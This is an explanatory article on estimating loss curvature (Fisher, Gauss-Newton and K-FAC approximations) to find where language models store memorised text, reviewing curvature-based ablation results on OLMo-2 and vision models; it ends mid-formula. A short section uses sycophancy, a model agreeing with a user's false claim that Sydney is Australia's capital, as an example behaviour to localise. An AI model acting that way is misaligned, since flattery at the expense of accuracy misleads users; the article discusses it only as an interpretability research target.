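# Using loss curvature to locate where behaviours are stored in language models

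## Loss curvature, Fisher information and the K-FAC approximation

Loss curvature is the second derivative of a neural network's error with respect to its weights. It measures how sharply the error bends when the weights move in a given direction. Engineers first wanted it for training, because an optimiser that has curvature information can take longer steps in directions where the curvature is low. More recently, some researchers have estimated the curvature of trained language models to infer which parts of the weights carry memorised text, factual recall, reasoning or habits such as flattering the user. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, sorts the components of a model's weight matrices by curvature and compares how different tasks use them.

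Other researchers doubt that curvature can be interpreted this way. One difficulty is that nobody can compute the full curvature of a model with billions of weights, so every study uses a substitute. These substitutes differ, and some have confusingly similar names.

### Weights, loss and the Hessian

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Here θ is the list of all the weights, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and p(y|x) is the probability the model gives y. The loss on one prediction is −log p(y|x). It is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. L(θ) is the average loss over a dataset. Its gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of L with respect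 to each weight, and training consists of many small steps against the gradient.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. Its entry for weights i and j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Together the gradient and the Hessian give the standard second-order expansion of the loss around the trained weights, for a small displacement δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero and only the last term remains. Large models stop training somewhat short of a minimum, so this holds only roughly, and the gradient may be far from zero on data unlike the training data. Where it holds, the eigenvectors of H are the natural directions to examine. Moving a distance t along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by ½λt². If λ is large, small changes in that direction raise the loss a lot, and if λ is near zero, the weights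 can move in that direction with almost no effect on the loss.

The expansion is local, so it does not support firm conclusions about large changes to the weights. The Hessian also depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the same weights process arithmetic problems instead of web pages, L is an average over different inputs and H is a different matrix. This dependence lets researchers connect curvature with a behaviour by estimating the curvature over inputs on which the behaviour occurs.

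The Hessian of a large language model is too big to work with directly. The main language model that Merullo and colleagues study, OLMo-2 7B, is openly documented and has about seven billion weights, so its Hessian would have around 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian

One simplification comes from cutting the loss into two stages. The network first turns the weights and the input into a vector of scores f, one per token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the actual token gives the loss. Differentiating twice through both stages produces two terms for each prediction:

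H = JᵀCJ + Σₘ rₘ ∇²fₘ

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and C is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores. The first derivative of the loss with respect to the m-th score is rₘ, and ∇²fₘ is the Hessian of that score with respect to the weights. The average of JᵀCJ over the data is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. It equals the Hessian that the loss would have if the scores were linear in the weights near their current values.

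For softmax, the two derivatives are r = p − e and C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is the vector with a 1 at the actual token and 0 elsewhere. The residual r multiplies every term that the GGN leaves out of the Hessian. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) prove a bound on the difference between the Hessian and the GGN that shrinks as the residuals shrink. The two matrices coincide when the model fits every example perfectly, but no language model fits ordinary text that well, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

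When the fit is imperfect, the Hessian and the GGN can differ even in sign. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the GGN with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test case for optimisers whose simplest version is (1 − u)² + (v − u²)². At u = 0, v = 1, the true second derivative in u is −2, so the function curves downward in that direction, but the corresponding entry of the GGN is +2. The GGN never has a negative eigenvalue when the loss is convex in the scores, as softmax cross-entropy is. This helps optimisers, but it means that someone mapping a model cannot use the GGN to detect downward curvature.

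The cut between the two stages can also be made in different places. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the first stage only passes the weights along and the second computes the loss from them, the "Gauss-Newton" matrix is the full Hessian. For language models, the cut is conventionally made at the scores.

### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics and starts from a different problem, namely how much a model's predictions change when its weights do. It is

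F = E[ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

where x ranges over the dataset and y is a token drawn from the model's own predicted distribution, whatever token the data happen to contain. To estimate it, a researcher runs text through the model and draws a token from the prediction at each position. The next step is to compute the gradient that the model would have received had that token been correct, multiply the gradient by its own transpose, and average. One draw per prediction is usual in practice, according to Dangel and colleagues, and the estimate converges to the exact Fisher as the number of draws grows.

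The Fisher is a curvature matrix in its own right. When the parameters move by a small displacement δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. This quantity does not depend on the correct answers, so a direction has high Fisher curvature if moving along it changes the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions were correct.

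For language models, the Fisher and the GGN are the same matrix. The Fisher can also be defined as the average of −∇²log p(y|x), again with y drawn from the model. This second derivative is the sum of the two terms above, JᵀCJ and the residual term. When y is drawn from p, the average of e is p, so the residual p − e averages to zero and the second term disappears. C depends on p but not on y, so averaging over y leaves JᵀCJ unchanged, and this is the GGN. Kunstner and colleagues state the general condition, which is that the output distribution must belong to an exponential family with the network's scores as its natural parameters. Softmax with cross-entropy meets this condition, as does squared error for regression.

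By the same argument, the Fisher and the Hessian both average the second derivative of −log p(y|x) over the same inputs, but the Hessian uses the tokens in the data, while the Fisher uses tokens drawn from the model. They would therefore agree, on a large enough dataset, if the model's predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies of continuations. This condition is weaker than a perfect fit to every example, but it will fail on the kinds of text the model predicts badly.

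The empirical Fisher uses the outer-product formula with tokens from the data instead of tokens sampled from the model. It takes little extra computation because training already computes these gradients, but it can be a poor substitute for the Fisher. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and two possible tokens, and gives the token "yes" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the data always contain "yes", the empirical Fisher equals (1 − p)². The Hessian, the GGN and the Fisher all equal p(1 − p), because the logit is linear in θ.

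| Probability the model gives to the token in the data | Hessian, GGN and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The empirical Fisher is 99 times too small when the fit is close and 99 times too large when the fit is bad. The top row resembles a passage that a model can recite word for word, where it gives nearly every next token a probability close to 1. Anyone comparing the curvature of recited text with that of other text needs to know which matrix was used.

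Kunstner and colleagues stress that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample-based estimate of the Fisher, because its labels come from the wrong distribution. It fits the formal definition of a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix if one splits the computation after the probability of the observed token instead of at the scores, but it is then no longer guaranteed to be close to the Hessian. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described it as considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. Many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, and some machine-learning papers write "Fisher" when they mean the empirical one. Kunstner and colleagues also found third-party implementations of known algorithms that had swapped one for the other. They worried more about wrong conclusions in work that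 uses the matrix to study networks than about slow optimisers.

### K-FAC for one weight matrix

The Fisher of a large model has as many entries as its Hessian, so using the Fisher does not solve the problem of size. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, a compact approximation designed for training. K-FAC first sets to zero all curvature that couples one weight matrix with another. This leaves one square block of the Fisher for each weight matrix, which K-FAC then approximates.

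A weight matrix W receives a vector of activations a from the layer below and outputs s = Wa. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises sᵢ by that amount times aⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ, and the full gradient for W is the outer product g aᵀ. Two vectors therefore describe the whole gradient for a single prediction, even when W has millions of entries.

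The Fisher entry for a pair of weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average of the product of their gradients, E[gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ]. K-FAC replaces this with E[gᵢgₖ] E[aⱼaₗ]. The replacement would be exact if products of gradients were statistically independent of products of activations. In matrix form,

F_W = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ] ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = G ⊗ A

G is called the gradient covariance and A the activation covariance, although both are averages of products computed without subtracting the mean. The Kronecker product G ⊗ A is the matrix formed by replacing each entry of G with that entry times the whole of A. Some papers write A ⊗ G instead. The order depends only on whether one flattens W by rows or by columns, and Dangel and colleagues note that anyone implementing K-FAC has to keep track of this.

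Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. For example, suppose a and g are single numbers, with a = 2 and g = 0 on half the tokens and a = 0 and g = 2 on the other half. The gradient ga is always zero, so the true Fisher is also zero, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4. K-FAC is exact for its block whenever either the activations or the backpropagated gradients are the same for every example.

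K-FAC takes far less storage than the exact Fisher block. A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, so its exact Fisher block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take over a petabyte at four bytes each. The K-FAC factors G and A are each 4096 by 4096, so together they have about 34 million entries and take about 134 megabytes.

To collect the two factors for OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the inputs to each matrix in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a transformer layer that process each position separately) and the gradients at its output. They sampled the labels from the model's own predictions, so the procedure estimates the Fisher rather than the empirical Fisher and needs no labelled examples of any behaviour.

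The factored form also makes the eigenvectors easy to find. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then the rank-one matrix uvᵀ is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. These rank-one matrices, ordered by λμ, form the curvature basis. Each has the same shape as W and can be treated as a component of it. The component detects the pattern v in the incoming activations and adds the pattern u to the output.

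A 2 by 2 weight matrix shows the whole construction. Let A = diag(4, 1) and G = diag(9, 1). The first input is then larger on average than the second, and the loss depends more strongly on the first output than on the second. Because both matrices are diagonal, the four directions of the curvature basis are just the four individual weights:

| Weight | Connects | Eigenvalue λμ |
|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | input 1 to output 1 | 9 × 4 = 36 |
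| W₁₂ | input 2 to output 1 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| W₂₁ | input 1 to output 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| W₂₂ | input 2 to output 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Near a minimum, moving W₁₁ by 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 36 × 0.01 = 0.18. Moving W₂₂ by the same amount raises it by 0.005. The eigenvalues sum to 50, and W₁₁ accounts for 72 per cent of that. In a real model A and G are not diagonal, so each eigenvector mixes many weights.

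High curvature here means large inputs, large gradients or both, averaged over the dataset. A direction that matters greatly for a few examples and not at all for the rest will therefore have low curvature. The eigenvalue also doesn't measure how much of a direction the weight matrix contains. Suppose W₁₁ is 0.1 and W₂₂ is 3. By the same quadratic formula, setting W₁₁ to zero raises the loss by 0.18, while setting W₂₂ to zero raises it by ½ × 1 × 9 = 4.5, even though W₂₂ has the lowest curvature of the four. A low-curvature direction is therefore not necessarily safe to remove. The quadratic expansion also strictly holds only for small changes, and removing a direction is a larger one.

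Two refinements to K-FAC come up often in work on language models. The first is the eigenvalue correction, EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018. It keeps the eigenvectors uvᵀ but replaces each product λμ with the measured average squared gradient along that direction. The second deals with weight sharing. A language model applies the same weight matrix at every token position, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum of outer products instead of a single one. Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, distinguish an "expand" version of K-FAC, which treats each position as a separate example, from a "reduce" version, which pools the positions first. Next-token prediction has a loss term at every position, so it belongs to the expand setting. Merullo and colleagues follow that version when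 they average over positions.

### Sycophancy and three meanings of "stored here"

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model that would name Canberra as Australia's capital if asked neutrally might agree with a user who says it is Sydney. Sycophancy is a harder test for curvature methods than recitation, which can be identified exactly by checking whether the output matches the training passage. Sycophancy can occur on any topic and in any wording, and whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the model would otherwise have said. The quality of a curvature estimate for sycophancy is therefore limited by how well the chosen prompts and answers represent it.

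The claim that a set of weight directions "stores" a behaviour such as sycophancy is a localisation claim, and the evidence for such claims can vary considerably in strength.

The weakest kind is predictive, meaning that the directions respond differently when the behaviour occurs than when it does not. Merullo and colleagues measure this without changing the model. They use an activation ratio, which is the size of Cx on memorised inputs divided by its size on ordinary inputs, where C is a component of a weight matrix and x is the vector of activations entering that matrix. Directions that respond whenever a user states an opinion would predict sycophancy very well on a dataset where stated opinions and agreement occur together, but they might respond just as strongly when the model goes on to disagree.

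A researcher can go further and ablate the directions, deleting them to see whether the behaviour disappears or weakens. Merullo and colleagues remove low-curvature components and test whether the model can still recite memorised text. They call this weight editing, but ablation is the more exact term because the procedure only removes components. A successful ablation shows that the behaviour depended on the deleted directions, at least in the model as it stood, but not that those directions were specific to the behaviour. For example, a model that can no longer work out what the user believes will stop agreeing with the user's false beliefs, but it will have lost many other abilities too.

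Editing, in the narrower sense, changes the weights along the chosen directions to produce a different behaviour that the researcher specified beforehand. An edit against sycophancy might aim for a model that corrects the remark about Sydney but still accepts a correction when the user is right. Success would show that the directions give control over the behaviour, but they could still act downstream of its cause. For example, an edit near the output could suppress phrases that express agreement without changing whatever earlier computation favoured agreeing.

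## The case that the curvature spectrum shows how a behaviour is stored

Merullo and colleagues argue that the components of a weight matrix with high average curvature carry computations the model uses on most text, while those with low curvature carry computations it uses on very little text, especially passages it can recite. If they are right, a behaviour's place in the ordering of components by curvature indicates whether the model performs it with general machinery or with narrow directions that serve few inputs. The evidence consists of activation ratios, an ablation and the ablated model's scores on many benchmarks.

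The argument has to deal with an apparent contradiction, because earlier researchers had associated memorisation with high curvature, not low.

### Sharp one at a time, flat on average

The earlier work relies on a definition of memorisation that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019. It compares models from many training runs that include a given example with models from many runs that leave it out. The example's memorisation score is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of giving it the label in the dataset. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near 0, because a model trained without it would still label it "cat". The same photograph with the label "truck" scores near 1, because only a model trained on it would label it "truck". Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of models to estimate these scores for two image datasets.

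In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) looked for a measure that takes less compute. For each training image, they estimated how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change, using the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image. They averaged this over the epochs of a single training run. Their scores had a cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than correlations of the same size would be, because two lists of mostly positive numbers have a positive cosine similarity even when they are unrelated.

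Garg and colleagues tested this more directly and found stronger evidence. They deliberately mislabelled 1 to 10 per cent of the images in three datasets and overfitted networks to them. A random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random correctly labelled one 84 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the proportion of images mislabelled.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, then looked for a theoretical reason. They proved that, with high probability and under several assumptions about the training algorithm,

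|mem(i)| ≤ E[Curv(i)]/L + c

where mem(i) is the memorisation score of example i, L is an upper limit on the loss, and Curv(i) is the trace of the input Hessian for a model trained without the example. High curvature therefore permits memorisation but does not imply it. The bound may also be very loose. For m training examples, the constant c includes the term (4m − 1)γ/L, where γ limits the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data. A memorisation score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when c is below 1. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, γ would have to be smaller than about L/200,000, and a network that memorises its training data is unlikely to come close to that. The measured association between curvature and memorisation is better evidence than the theorem.

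Both groups measured curvature with respect to the input, whereas Merullo and colleagues need curvature with respect to the weights. They treat this difference as unimportant here, and there is some reason to agree. For a layer that computes s = Wx, let K be the Hessian of the loss with respect to s. The Hessian is WᵀKW with respect to x and K ⊗ xxᵀ with respect to W. If the loss curves sharply in s, both will usually be large. But the Hessian for the weights can be small while the one for the input is large, for example when x is small, so the input results make sharp curvature in the weights likely but don't establish it.

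Merullo and colleagues then move from single examples to the average over a dataset, where shared directions become sharper than private ones. Suppose a shared direction has curvature 1 on every example in a dataset of 1,000, so its average curvature is 1. A private direction has curvature 50 on one memorised example and 0 on the other 999, so its average is 50/1,000 = 0.05. The private direction is therefore 50 times sharper than the shared one on the memorised example, but 20 times flatter on average.

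They explain the reversal by writing that sharp directions belonging to particular examples "largely cancel in the average". This is not quite right for the matrix they estimate. On a single input, the Fisher curvature along a direction v is the average of (v·∇log p)², which is never negative, so averaging over other examples can dilute it but not cancel it. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, correctly describe the effect as suppression by a factor of about one over the dataset size.

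A direction's average curvature is roughly the fraction of inputs that use it multiplied by its curvature on those inputs. In the toy case, a direction with curvature 50 on 20 of the 1,000 examples would average 1, so its eigenvalue would not distinguish it from the shared direction. A general skill that the text rarely requires could therefore have the same average curvature as a memorised passage.

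Recited text may also have low curvature for a reason unrelated to dilution. As in the one-weight example above, the Fisher is small wherever the model gives one token nearly all the probability. A passage the model recites confidently therefore adds little to the average, even if it occurs often. Garg and colleagues averaged over all of training, so their scores include epochs before the network had fitted an image. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature only in the finished model and did not separate the effects of confidence and dilution.

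### From curvature to an edited weight matrix

The edit begins with the K-FAC factors G and A described above. Let U_G and U_A be the matrices whose columns are the eigenvectors of G and A. The first step rewrites a weight matrix W in the curvature basis:

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

The entry Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the amount of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ that W contains. Merullo and colleagues call each component's eigenvalue, λᵢμⱼ, its curvature mass. The procedure sorts the components by mass and keeps them from the top down until their masses add up to a chosen fraction ρ of the total. It sets every other Cᵢⱼ to zero and converts the result back to an ordinary weight matrix:

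W_edited = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the components it kept

In the 2 by 2 example above, the masses were 36, 9, 4 and 1, with a total of 50. At ρ = 0.6, the edit must keep components with a combined mass of at least 30. W₁₁ alone has 36, so the edit sets the other three weights to zero. At ρ = 0.75, the edit must keep at least 37.5, so it also keeps W₁₂. The fraction of curvature mass that an edit keeps can therefore be very different from the fraction of components it keeps.

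The cut also doesn't necessarily fall between shared and private directions. Suppose each of the 1,000 examples in the toy case has its own private direction. Averaged over the examples, the private directions have a total curvature of 50, against 1 for the shared direction. An edit at ρ = 0.6 would keep the shared direction and 592 of the private ones.

Merullo and colleagues therefore had to find good settings by trial. They tried retaining between 60 and 90 per cent of the curvature mass in various groups of up to three layers. Each feed-forward block of OLMo-2 has three weight matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. For the 7B model, they settled on retaining 60 per cent in the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. They compared settings on 500 passages that they knew the model had memorised. Goodfire's companion explainer, *Understanding Memorization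 via Loss Curvature*, acknowledges this use of labelled data and suggests that later work might do without it.

The ranking by λᵢμⱼ leaves out Cᵢⱼ. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project by omrifahn on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes ranking by λᵢμⱼ|Cᵢⱼ|² instead, which is twice the quadratic estimate of how much the loss would rise from deleting the component. This would put W₂₂ ahead of W₁₁ in the earlier example where their values were 3 and 0.1. It would be the natural ranking for shrinking a model with the smallest rise in loss. It suits Merullo and colleagues' purpose less well, because they want to find rarely used directions even where removing them would raise the loss substantially.

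### Activation ratios and recitation

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised and ordinary text activate the curvature basis differently. They projected the activations entering each feed-forward matrix onto the eigenvectors of A, so the gradients affect only the order of the directions. At layer 22 of the 7B model, activations along the bottom half of the directions were 23.1 per cent stronger for memorised text than for ordinary text. Along the top tenth, they were 26 per cent stronger for ordinary text. The bands in between fell in the expected order. This gives some support to the idea of a spectrum, though other differences between the two sets of text could also shift these ratios.

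The main test was recitation. Merullo and colleagues searched Dolma, an open training corpus for the OLMo models, for passages where the model could continue a 64-token opening with the next 48 tokens exactly. They removed near-duplicates, kept 1,000 passages, used half to choose settings and held out the rest for evaluation. Many of the passages are boilerplate, such as HTML tutorials and lists of numbers. A second set, used only for evaluation, contained 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply.

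They compared their edit with two others. The first, BalancedSubnet (Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2025), learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text, so it needs examples of what the model should forget. The second, truncation by singular value decomposition (SVD), writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components and deletes the smallest ones. It uses only the weights, without any text or gradients.

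| OLMo-2 model and edit | Dolma passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
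| 1B, SVD truncation | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

The K-FAC edit nearly eliminated exact recitation of the Dolma passages and also stopped the model from reciting most of the quotations. After BalancedSubnet, the 7B model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations, which suggests that the method had mainly learned to suppress the kind of text in its list. Given a memorised opening, the BalancedSubnet model tended to print the word "measure" over and over, whereas the K-FAC model usually continued with different but readable text.

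The edit raises perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss increased by about 0.18 per token. Merullo and colleagues' claim that their method achieves lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds for the 7B model but not for the 1B model, where BalancedSubnet's perplexity is about one point lower.

Exact recitation is also a sensitive measure. If an edit left each token with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the model would complete only about 9 per cent of 48-token passages without error. Merullo and colleagues therefore also counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to recover the original text. After the K-FAC edit, the count was about 70 per cent of the passage length for Dolma and 63 per cent for the quotations. The continuations had changed substantially, although a single wrong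 token early on can change the rest of a continuation.

Some of the memorised text was still recoverable. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the prompt's position, the average exact match length rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. BalancedSubnet and SVD truncation showed similar increases. Older unlearning methods had done worse, with matches of about 35 tokens after the perturbation.

### Vision models

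Image classifiers offer a cleaner test, because researchers can choose in advance what the network must memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10 per cent of the images. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network could fit those images only by memorising them. Each of these images also has a correct label, so the researchers could test whether the network used general knowledge to classify it correctly once the memorised label was removed.

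They edited the first and last feed-forward blocks, retaining 75 per cent of the curvature mass.

| Vision model | Random labels reproduced | Correct labels given to the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

This result is probably the paper's best evidence that the method separates memorised from general structure. Indiscriminate damage could have made the network forget the random labels, but it would not have led it to classify two thirds of those images correctly. Accuracy on new images also rose, though it stayed below the 77.2 per cent that the same architecture reached without random labels.

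The separation also depended partly on how the network was trained. Merullo and colleagues trained several versions with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights. More weight decay generally produced a sharper difference between the top and bottom of the curvature spectrum, and the difference jumped at about the usual setting. A model trained differently might therefore not show the pattern as clearly.

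### What curvature adds to plain truncation

The main language-model result is a problem for the theory, because SVD truncation, which uses no information about curvature, nearly matched K-FAC on the 7B model. The two methods differed by two Dolma passages out of 500 (3.4 against 3.0 per cent) and by about seven quotations out of 512. Truncation also had slightly lower perplexity.

Merullo and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that a trained matrix may be most sensitive to the input patterns that are largest on average. Its leading singular vectors would then resemble the leading eigenvectors of A, and truncation would accidentally approximate the curvature edit. They did not measure this overlap directly. Alternatively, recitation may be so fragile that deleting almost any large set of minor components would disrupt it. Deleting random directions while holding perplexity equal would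 help distinguish these explanations, but Merullo and colleagues do not report this control. Bernstein and colleagues plot a random-direction control for their own, much smaller networks but do not discuss the result in their text.

Curvature seems to contribute something in the other experiments. On the 1B model, the K-FAC edit left 27.7 per cent of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6 per cent for truncation, and gave slightly lower perplexity. In the vision model, K-FAC recovered 7.6 percentage points more of the correct labels and scored 3.9 points higher on new images. The activation ratios also support this, because the singular vectors of the language model separated memorised from ordinary text at a few layers but did not sort them consistently from top to bottom.

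Even so, the language-model comparison varies the layers edited as well as the basis. The best K-FAC setting changed two matrices in each of three layers, while the best truncation setting changed layer 21, mostly in its gate projection. The choice of layers could account for some of the difference or similarity between the methods. A fair conclusion is that curvature improves the separation in some models, and that truncation without curvature achieves much of the suppression of recitation.

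### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on a range of benchmarks. Abilities other than recitation survived to different degrees, which suggests that low-curvature directions serve more than recitation. In the main comparison, the model retained 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on open-book questions, where the prompt contains the source of the answer. It retained 74 to 86 per cent on closed-book questions, where it has to supply the fact itself, 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics, and 3 to 16 per cent on recitation.

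Some of the individual results are more informative than these ranges:

| Task | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet | Share retained after K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 106% |
| TriviaQA with a source | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 95% |
| TriviaQA without a source | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 | 83% |
| PopQA (closed-book facts) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 | 74% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 66% |
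| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 40% |

TriviaQA was tested both with and without the source in the prompt. The edited model kept much more of its original score when the source was there, so the edit seems to have harmed recall of the fact more than understanding of the question. The comparison with BalancedSubnet helps to rule out general damage as the cause of the drop in arithmetic, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than K-FAC did, yet kept 90 per cent of the GSM8K score. It also suppressed many memorised passages without losing much arithmetic, although it was far less effective on the quotations.

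The order is less clear across the full set of results. Multistep arithmetic kept only 40 per cent of its score, well below the range that Merullo and colleagues give for mathematics. The score for navigating from written directions, which requires reasoning as well as keeping track of steps, fell from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent. The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions is also weak evidence. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the gain is a net change of 12 answers.

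A GSM8K question about the total number of sheep in three cities illustrates the problem with arithmetic. Both the original and the edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. Their reasoning was the same until the last line, where the original model gave the sum as 260 and the edited model gave 220. Other answers diverged more, but the subject scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, are consistent with a narrow deficit. Mathematics fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while computer science stayed at about 26 per cent.

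The edit reduced recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Performance barely changed on frequent relations, such as the largest city in a country, but accuracy fell by up to 78 per cent of its original value on the least frequent ones, such as the chief executive of a company. Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by a proxy for frequency taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the ranking is approximate. The result still fits dilution well, because directions that many examples use keep a high average curvature and survive the edit, while rare facts depend on directions that few examples use.

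Activation ratios gave similar predictions for a few tasks. In layers 23 to 25, memorised text activated the bottom of the curvature spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark that the edit hardly affected. Simple sums activated the bottom of the spectrum more than ordinary text did, and the edit made the model worse at them. This agreement is encouraging because the ratios come from the unedited model. However, Merullo and colleagues report it only for selected tasks and do not calculate how accurately the ratios predict the edit's harm across all the benchmarks.

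They also report no benchmark scores for the model after SVD truncation. If truncation produced the same order, from logic down to arithmetic, the order might reflect how easily each ability breaks instead of anything specific to curvature. This omission is significant because the benchmarks are the main reason for extending the theory from recitation to other behaviours.

Merullo and colleagues say they are speculating about why some tasks depend more on low-curvature directions. Arithmetic might use memorised sums or narrow rules of thumb, but the directions could also hold precise, sophisticated structure that serves few inputs, and ablation alone would not show which is true. The researchers do not claim to have deleted memories permanently, since memorised text might return after further training. They warn that estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. They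 do not expect this to affect the edit, but it could affect other analyses. In its explainer, Goodfire calls the method immature and sometimes heavy-handed.

They also make a modest claim about location, proposing that many memories share a region of the curvature spectrum, not that each has its own location in the weights. This is compatible with a result that *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of studying how models change during training, attributes to Huang and colleagues: verbatim memorisation depends on general language-modelling abilities and not on specific weights alone. There is still some tension between the two findings, because if recitation relies heavily on general abilities, removing narrow directions may interrupt it without removing most of what makes it possible.

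### Evidence from other networks

Independent support so far comes from much smaller networks. The Hugging Face project is meant to reproduce the 1B result, but it lists the published figures as targets and includes no measurements of its own. omrifahn points out that Merullo and colleagues do not specify which layers they edited in the 1B model, so anyone repeating that experiment has to guess.

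Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network was small enough to calculate each layer's exact Fisher matrix, which avoids any error from K-FAC. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the top k eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for near-maximum accuracy on real pictures, while accuracy on the memorised noise stayed below 30 per cent. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together, and no choice of k separated them.

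The result was less clear when they mislabelled 10 per cent of the real pictures instead. The first layer still treated correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures differently. In a later layer, the separation was good when they calculated the Fisher from correctly labelled pictures alone, but weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. When they combined all the layers, adding the mislabelled pictures removed the separation almost entirely. We would expect this problem from dilution, because mislabelled pictures are not rare when they make up 10 per cent of the dataset. A curvature spectrum can therefore fail to isolate memorised content if the data used to estimate it contain too much of that content.

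Bernstein and colleagues also checked whether low-curvature directions are really private. For each eigenvector they calculated a participation ratio,

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

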